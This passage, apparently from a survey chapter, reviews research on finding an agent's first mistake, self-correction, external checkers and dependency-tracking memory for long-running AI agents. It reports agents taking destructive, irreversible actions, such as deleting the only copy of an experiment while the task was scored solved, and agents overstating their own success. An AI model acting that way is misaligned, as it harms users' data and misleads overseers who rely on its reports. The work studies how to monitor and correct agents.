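In the sales-database example, the new database probably runs on a server outside the folder. Rewinding to before step 3 would then remove the conversion code but leave thousands of wrongly converted rows in place. The agent could delete those rows and convert the sales again. But if the owner had already used February's inflated figures in a tax return, correcting the return would take a new filing. The agent would therefore need to check the time zone before sending the report.

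## Second models that search a run for its first mistake

Rolling back or restarting a run requires knowing that it has gone wrong, and preferably where. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model can detect this by reading a run and naming its first mistake. They had human annotators mark the first mistake in a large set of agent runs, then asked six leading models to find the same steps. They also trained a small model, Scout, for the task.

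### How the annotators marked mistakes

The set contains 2,518 runs. In 1,851 of them agents worked on Terminal-Bench tasks, which Rahman and colleagues class as computer use. In 565 they repaired real software from the SWE-bench collections, and in 102 they analysed biological data. A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions:

- It committed the agent to something, so merely reading a file did not count.
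- It was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It led the task away from a solution.

Two annotators marked each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 out of 1 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step came first.

Because of the second condition, this label can miss an early premise. In the sales-database example, the ten rows fit both time zones. An annotator might therefore call the guess at step 3 unsupported rather than wrong, and mark a later step or none. Mythos 5's initial belief that it had no internet access would not count either, because its operator had told it so.

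The runs divide as follows. The two rounded figures are worked out from the paper's totals and rates.

| | First mistake marked | No single mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 805 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up over several weak decisions. Their findings about what follows a first mistake don't cover these runs, and a tool that looks for one wrong step won't find the cause of the failure.

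### What happened after the first mistake

In 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never recovered, meaning it did not solve the task. In 38.5% it never noticed the mistake, judging by its written reasoning. In 72.6% it carried on with new actions or declared the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three a "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs, less than the roughly 19% expected if the three were unrelated.

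Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When there was no visible failure, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Annotators labeled the final step correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, so looking at the end of those runs would not have revealed the problem.

Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common mistakes overall (45%) but made up only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning were the most common first mistakes (46%) and made up 35% of all mistakes. Two judge models sorted the mistakes, and their agreement on the exact type was only 0.30, too low for a reliable count of false assumptions.

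Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the chances were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that errors spread, but a mixture of easy and hard runs could produce the same pattern even if they didn't.

Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, and one in ten is hard, with a 50% chance. All runs are equally long, and no step affects the next. Most wrong steps then come from the hard runs, where the next step is often wrong too. Across all runs, the chance of a wrong step is 3.6% after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one, close to the software figures. Some of the real effect is probably causal, since the experiments with planted errors found self-conditioning, but these percentages do not show how much.

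### Why software agents recovered more often

Software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of runs but still solved the task in 72%. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task in only 19% of runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects often come with tests, so an agent can change the code until a failing test passes without identifying which earlier step was wrong. Terminal tasks give less of this feedback, and an agent that detects a problem may have no way to confirm a repair.

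Noticing the mistake made little difference within either domain. Software agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not they noticed it, and terminal agents solved 18% when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. The software figure is a little above the overall 72%, perhaps because this breakdown leaves out some runs.

The explanation is plausible, but the domains also differ in task difficulty and in some of the harnesses. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast as directional because it rests on smaller samples. The 76% rate of failure to notice may also be too high. OpenHands, one of the harnesses in the software runs, does not record the agent's reasoning, so the rate would be inflated if the judge counted missing reasoning as failure to notice.

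### Six judges on the TRAVERSE benchmark

Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of the runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE. A judge model reads a whole run and gives the number of the step with the first mistake, or reports that there is none. The table shows how often each judge was right about runs that contained a mistake.

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within three steps |
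|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

The best scores were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on terminal runs. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on science runs, but half of the faulty science runs had fewer than ten steps, so there were fewer steps to choose from. A judge that picks a step within three of the mistake is still useful to a person debugging the run, but less useful for an automatic rollback, which could restore a point just after the mistake.

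The paper reports that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake than to locate it, but the evidence from software runs is weak. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, and 61% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the faulty runs, and 66% of its flags were correct. Since 306 of the 600 software runs contained a mistake, flagging every run would catch all the faulty ones and be correct 51% of the time. That would score 67.5% on F1, which combines the two rates, compared with 69.9% for GPT-5.5, the best judge.

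### Training Scout

Scout is a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the judges it competes with. Rahman and colleagues trained it on software and terminal runs in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash received each run with the correct label for every step and wrote an explanation of the labels. The researchers kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels.
2. Scout learned to reproduce these explanations on 1,904 runs.
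3. In reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and the training favoured those with higher rewards than the others in the group.

The reward for an analysis is

r = 0.7 × S + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with mistakes, S = R_c × R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. For a run without mistakes, S is 1 if Scout labels every step correct, and 0 otherwise.

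Suppose a run has 30 steps, 5 of them wrong. The table compares this reward with three simpler ones.

| Scout's labels | 1 only if all labels match | Average of R_c and R_i | R_c × R_i | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One sound step wrong, the rest correct | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Three wrong steps caught, five sound ones flagged | 0 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
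| All 30 labels right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every label has to match, almost every analysis of a long run scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Averaging the two shares gives half marks for calling every step correct, which is hard to beat because about 91% of the steps in the training data are correct. Multiplying the shares removes those half marks. But if none of the four analyses catches a real mistake, all four score zero and the model again has nothing to learn from. The V term fixes this by giving some credit to an analysis that correctly flags a run as faulty but picks the wrong step. Scout can't exploit this by flagging every run, because flagging a run without mistakes earns nothing.

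### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large judges do, including in the science runs, which were not in its training data. They give no table of Scout's scores to compare with the judges' results. The published gains come from a different use, in which an agent attempts each task several times and Scout picks the attempt to keep.

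| Benchmark | Single attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (science) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The Terminal-Bench test used five attempts at each of 89 tasks, so the gain is seven or eight tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the success rate was 84.3%. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than it looks, because the single-attempt figure there is for Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% with one attempt.

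Scout chose among finished runs. It ranked them by its estimate of the probability that each was correct, which does not require locating the first mistake. These results show that a small trained model can recognise a good run, but they do not test whether locating a mistake helps an agent repair it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could flag mistakes as they happen, but the monitor that saw only partial terminal runs rarely raised an alarm in time.

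Choosing among attempts also requires at least one good attempt. If all five agents read the sales database's times as local, Scout would choose among five wrong databases. The method suits test environments, where the other four attempts can be thrown away, but not tasks with irreversible actions.

Even a perfect search for the first mistake would miss some harm. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark scored its task as solved. An audit found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, 75% of them irreversible. In 54% of cases, the annotators had labelled the step as correct.

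### Reviewing one's own work

A cheaper option is to have the agent review its own work from time to time, but in 2023 this introduced more errors than it fixed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

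*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models have difficulty finding the error, as the TRAVERSE judges did. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct if it came from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word that usually precedes a correction, such as "Wait", reduced it by 89.3% on average, so the models already had much of the ability needed to correct their own errors.

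Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's readiness to reject a wrong claim depends on the claim's apparent source in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check the work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. With the repetition, the model explicitly rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

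Repeating the claim also shows the model where to look, which may account for part of the increase. In a further test on one model, setting the claim apart from the surrounding text produced some of the effect, and labelling it as coming from elsewhere added more. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Rejecting the claim openly could still help an agent if it then corrected its notes, where an unmentioned error would remain.

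A harness could use this method for a simple periodic review, copying a premise out of the agent's history and presenting it as someone else's claim to be checked. The wording matters because, although models adopted a wrong outside claim at most 3.3% of the time by default, a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed this resistance.

An agent's general impression of its work is a poor substitute for checking particular claims. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. This may be because a finished run contains many things that seem to support its result, such as the passing test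 in the sales-database example. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates.

### A checker that runs its own tests

A separate checker can look at an agent's files instead of relying on the agent's account of them. Naik, Chari and colleagues built one for data-science competitions on Kaggle (*AdaPRA*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspects the work of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model at regular intervals and again when the Qwen model tries to finish. The checker can read the files but not change them, and it writes and runs its own tests to check the work against a list of criteria.

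One task was to sort voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the worker labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and nothing in its transcript indicated an error. The checker opened the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip and traced the problem to the path. The worker then fixed it.

Across 38 of the easier competitions, the worker's average attempt ranked at the 51st percentile without the checker and the 61st with it. The paper's headline gain of 24.5 points is larger because it takes the best of five attempts and includes the benefit of a harness that keeps files between attempts. The checker accounts for 8.2 of those points. Some of the checker's effect may come from getting advice from a different and probably stronger model. Naik and colleagues had also based the initial criteria on earlier runs on the same competitions.

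How the checker reported its findings also mattered. An early version of the report listed every criterion, most of which the worker had met, and the worker's next action was much the same whether or not the report contained a failure. The final version lists only relevant failures.

### Blind spots that worker and checker share

A checker is unlikely to catch a premise that it would have accepted itself, as Guidance Gemini probably did in the Pokémon run. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency was stronger among more accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. That is a reason to use a checker from a different developer, but models' mistakes may also be growing more alike as the models improve.

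A more recent comparison appears to show less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the number of items both checkers in a pair got wrong, divided by the number at least one got wrong, then two unrelated checkers that each erred on 20% of items would overlap by about 11% by chance. The figures therefore show that the three models are far from interchangeable, but not that their errors are independent.

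A second model from a different developer also cannot help if the evidence is missing, because any model that reads only the ten ambiguous rows from the sales database could make the same guess.

### Whether an agent has settled or is right

*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, first published in June 2026, looks for a warning sign in the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of in the text it writes. The sign is convergence between repeated runs. Llama 3.1 70B answered each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. For each question, the researchers compared the hidden states of the ten runs at step 4 and then measured how much the runs varied in length.

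When runs had more similar hidden states, their behavior varied less, but the correlation was modest, at −0.35. It was −0.57 on easy questions and −0.02 on hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. Much of the correlation can be explained by retrieval, since runs that find the same documents tend to have similar states and behave alike. Similarity in the retrieved text predicted variability better, at −0.63, and once the researchers accounted for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction.

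The similarity of the states also did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. It averaged 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for those on which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. The signal therefore indicates only whether an agent has settled. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than adding filler text of the same length did, but it did not improve accuracy. Such a signal could help decide which runs to examine, but examining them would require another check.

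### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 10% of runs rest on a wrong premise. A check catches 70% of the wrong premises and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with a wrong premise | 70 | 30 |
| 900 runs with a sound premise | 45 | 855 |

The check correctly flags 7% of all runs and wrongly flags 4.5%, so about 61% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of premises were wrong, it would correctly flag 0.7% of runs and wrongly flag 4.95%, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

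The check's value depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If the agent repairs half of the rightly flagged runs and ruins a fifth of the wrongly flagged ones, the check saves 35 runs in 1,000 and loses 9. If the agent instead repairs a fifth of the rightly flagged runs and ruins half of the wrongly flagged ones, the check saves 14 and loses about 22.

Repeating the check can make the results worse. Suppose the harness checks each run five times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which comes to 204 of the 900 sound runs. If each check also had an independent 70% chance of catching a wrong premise, repetition would catch nearly all of them. But if the checker misses the same 30 every time, it will still catch only 70.

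Interrupting a run can make an agent much less likely to succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Its predictions scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several documents, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most about 4 points.

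They express the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failing runs that it rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. The result is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on the simulated household ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the critic would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent there failed 89% of the time, and interventions did help slightly. An agent that usually succeeds would have lost heavily at those rates.

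Even with perfect predictions, interrupting would have raised success on the document questions by only 4 to 8 points, while choosing perfectly between two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11. This supports using a verifier as Rahman and colleagues used Scout, if the agent can safely attempt the task more than once.

Nearly all the damage on these questions came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening so early. That advice fits long tasks poorly, because a wrong premise is easiest to fix near the start. But their standard warnings included only a prediction that the agent was likely to fail, with nothing specific to check. After an alarm about the time zone in the sales database, the agent could instead ask the owner, and if the premise turned out to be sound,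 the false alarm would have led to one unnecessary message.

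## Truth maintenance: recording what each belief rests on

After a check shows that a premise is false, the agent still has to find everything it built on that premise. The sales-database agent took the five hours out of its conversion code but overlooked the old test. When that test later failed, the agent put the error back. If it had recorded what depended on the time zone, it could have looked up the test. In the study of failed multi-agent runs, recording the source of each stored fact was the most direct control in 20 of 95 runs, more than any other control.

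AI researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s, for programs that reasoned with formal rules. They called their solution truth maintenance, although it keeps beliefs consistent with the reasons for them and doesn't check whether those reasons are true.

### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that records each conclusion a problem solver draws, along with its justifications. Each justification lists beliefs that the problem solver must hold and beliefs that it must not hold. A conclusion is "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied. Otherwise it is "out", which means it is unsupported but not necessarily false.

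The list of beliefs that must not be held lets a system record an assumption. For example, the sales-database agent could believe the times are local because ten rows fit the shop's hours and it knows of nothing that contradicts local time.

At step 31 the hourly table shows sales after midnight, when the shop was shut. This contradicts two assumptions taken together: that the times are local, and that staff recorded each sale when it happened. If the agent reports the contradiction, the system responds as follows:

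1. It traces the contradiction back through the justifications to the two assumptions.
2. It picks one of them, say local time, and records a reason against it, so the assumption goes out.
3. It re-examines every belief that relied on local time. Each one goes out unless another justification supports it.
4. It does the same for beliefs that relied on those, until nothing changes.

A rollback to before step 3 would also discard the agent's row count, which doesn't depend on the time zone. Doyle's system would keep the count because it removes beliefs according to the reasons recorded for them, not the order in which they were formed.

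It also rules out circular support. The agent's matching daily totals depended on the assumption of local time, so they cannot justify keeping that assumption once its original reason is gone.

The problem solver still has to notice the contradiction, because the system treats each belief as a symbol and does not interpret it. An agent that overlooked the sales after midnight would get no help. The system might also withdraw the wrong assumption at step 2 and conclude that staff had recorded some sales late.

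### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare what follows from assuming local time with what follows from assuming UTC. De Kleer removed this restriction in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). He had worked on finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program assumes that each component works and predicts the measurements. If a prediction is wrong, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be false. The most useful next measurement gives the most information about the assumptions still in question.

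In this version, each conclusion has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. The system also records every combination of assumptions known to conflict, which de Kleer calls a "nogood", and removes from the labels any set that contains a nogood.

The table applies this to the sales database before the agent notices the sales after midnight. L is the assumption that the old times are local, U that they are in UTC, and P that staff recorded sales promptly. L and U cannot both be true, so {L, U} is a nogood from the start.

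| Belief | Justification | Label | If L is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both databases have the same row count and revenue | The agent's counts | No assumptions needed | Survives |
| The code turns 19:12 into 00:12 | The test's output | No assumptions needed | Survives |
| The ten rows date from opening hours | The rows, the shop's hours, and either L or U | {L}, {U} | Survives under U |
| Winter times need five hours added | L and the owner's request for UTC | {L} | Falls |
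| The test should expect 00:12 | The need to add five hours | {L} | Falls |
| The new database's times are right | The need to add five hours, and the code's output | {L} | Falls |
| The new daily totals are right | The new times being right, and P | {L, P} | Falls |
| The old times can be copied unchanged | U and the owner's request for UTC | {U} | Survives |

The test's output survives because the code really does add five hours. What falls is the belief that it should.

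The hourly table makes {L, P} a nogood. The daily totals immediately lose their only label, but the belief that the new times are right keeps its label {L}, because late bookkeeping could still explain the sales after midnight. An agent that prefers this explanation would have to give up P, and with it the daily totals the owner asked for. If the owner then confirms that the old times are in UTC, L becomes a nogood by itself, and the remaining beliefs that depend on it lose their support too.

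To label a new conclusion, the system combines one set from each of its reasons in every possible way. In de Kleer's own example, x + y = 1 follows from {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 follows from {A, C} or {D, E}. Together they imply y = 0, which gives four combinations:

- {A, B, C}, which stays
- {A, B, C, D}, which the system drops because {A, B, C} is enough
- {A, B, D, E}, which it drops because {A, B, E} is a known nogood
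- {B, C, D, E}, which stays.

A group of n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer argues that real problems seldom require the system to consider every set, since most conflicts involve only a few assumptions. Labels can still become very long on complex problems.

### What does not carry over to language models

Both systems need a problem solver that reports every inference with its reasons. A language-model agent gives its reasons in prose, and it may omit some or state ones that had little to do with its choice. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, for example, stronger evidence changed what the model wrote about its target but barely changed how often it went ahead.

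Some premises exist only in a line of code, and no system can withdraw an assumption it hasn't recorded. De Kleer warns that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult even for formal programs.

Prose also makes it harder to tell when two statements express the same belief. De Kleer's method loses much of its value if a belief has two entries. An agent might record "sale times: New York local" in its notes and "timestamps are in Eastern Time" in a code comment. If it withdraws only the note, the comment still supports the conversion.

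Logging everything the agent reads would not fully solve this, because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, a conclusion can depend on records the agent never read. For example, an agent might conclude that no document gives the time zone. If a document giving it were added the next day, the conclusion would become false, but the log would not include that document.

Withdrawing a belief changes no files or database rows and recalls no messages, so it undoes even less than a rollback. It also doesn't show what is true instead. In an example from *REMM* (2026), a robot believes an object is in a bowl and infers the object's location from the bowl's. If the robot learns the object is no longer in the bowl, it withdraws the inferred location but then has to look for the object. Similarly, evidence against local time doesn't by itself establish UTC.

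Dependency records can still help with repairs if they cover files and database rows as well as beliefs, because the agent could then look up what it needs to fix. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, version and reason for each claim, and keeping a list of checks that earlier revisions left unresolved.

### Dependency records in agent memory

Several systems from 2026 apply these ideas to what agents remember. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a conversation checker that links each claim to its support. When someone withdraws a premise, the checker finds every recorded claim that depends on it and leaves the others alone. It can also flag a proposed reply that relies on the withdrawn premise.

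*TRACE* (2026) looks for unrecorded dependencies. A model first lists earlier statements that a later observation might invalidate, then checks each one against the original evidence. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel plan, but a conversation about trains does not. Since both steps rely on a model's judgement, the method can miss dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that misjudging dependencies can lead to missed or unnecessary revisions.

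Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for memories written in ordinary language. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and follows the links to memories that depended on it, such as restaurant suggestions. It keeps the old records to answer questions about the past. Without this tracing, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was limited because annotators supplied the links and all 100 cases had the same short chain of dependencies.

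### Tether and the revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Its system, Tether, is for agents that publish things such as software packages and remember which ones have passed a security check, so they don't have to repeat the check.

In one simulated history, a software library uses a model, and the model relies on a cryptographic key. In session 1, the agent checks all three and records that they pass. In session 23, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory supplies the library's passing result, which was correct when recorded, but nothing about the key. With an ordinary memory, the agent publishes the library without rechecking it.

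Tether handles such cases in three steps:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and some related records, then updates the memory. With each check result, it lists the exact versions of other items that the result depends on.
2. Before the agent handles a new request, a short program follows these links through the whole memory. If a passing result depends, directly or through a chain, on something that has failed or has a newer version, the program shows it to the agent as unsettled.
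3. The agent rechecks unsettled items and relies on memory for the rest.

"Unsettled" works much like "out" in Doyle's system, since it means that the agent has no current reason to think the item passes.

The main test used 60 simulated worlds set in software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests covering 2,903 items. GPT-6 Luna wrote the memories and acted as the agent. The comparison included three existing memory systems: Mem0, which stores separate facts; A-Mem, which links related notes; and Graphiti, which can mark a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it. The middle column of the table covers only items that should have failed because of something they depended on.

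| Memory | Such items published | Checks per item, all items |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Facts without links, all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. The memory without links used the same retrieval and almost the same instructions, so the links very probably account for the difference between 61.9% and 0.3%.

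Giving the agent more evidence did not work as well as marking results as unsettled. With the unlinked memory, the agent sometimes had a record of the underlying failure in view but relied on an outdated pass without checking. It still published the item in 199 of 318 such cases. When the researchers used Tether's links only to show the agent the records behind each result, it published 2.6% of the affected items.

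Tether was much less reliable when the user stated a dependency in a different session from the check. In a smaller set of 20 worlds, the agent published 0.6% of the affected items when the dependency and the check were in the same session, 9.4% when the dependency was in an earlier session and 22.1% when it was in a later one. The model writing the records had missed some of the links. The agent published 40 of 81 affected items when a link was missing from the records, but only 1 of 370 when every link was recorded.

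Long chains break more easily, since one missing link is enough. The quality of the records also depends on the model that writes them. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether let through 30% of the affected items, compared with 78% for the unlinked memory.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on 24 real security advisories for Go software. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent with Tether published none of the items that depended on the faulty software, while the agent with the unlinked memory published 62%. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, each agent published about two-thirds of the faulty software versions themselves. The notice gave only a range of version numbers, and the model writing the records often failed to mark the versions in that range as faulty.

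Even these tests are fairly weak evidence about false premises in long runs. Wang and colleagues designed the main benchmark themselves, and its messages state every dependency outright. The agent also has a checking tool that is always right. They did not test dependencies that a model has to infer, but in the sales-database example the agent would have had to recognise for itself that its code depended on a guess.
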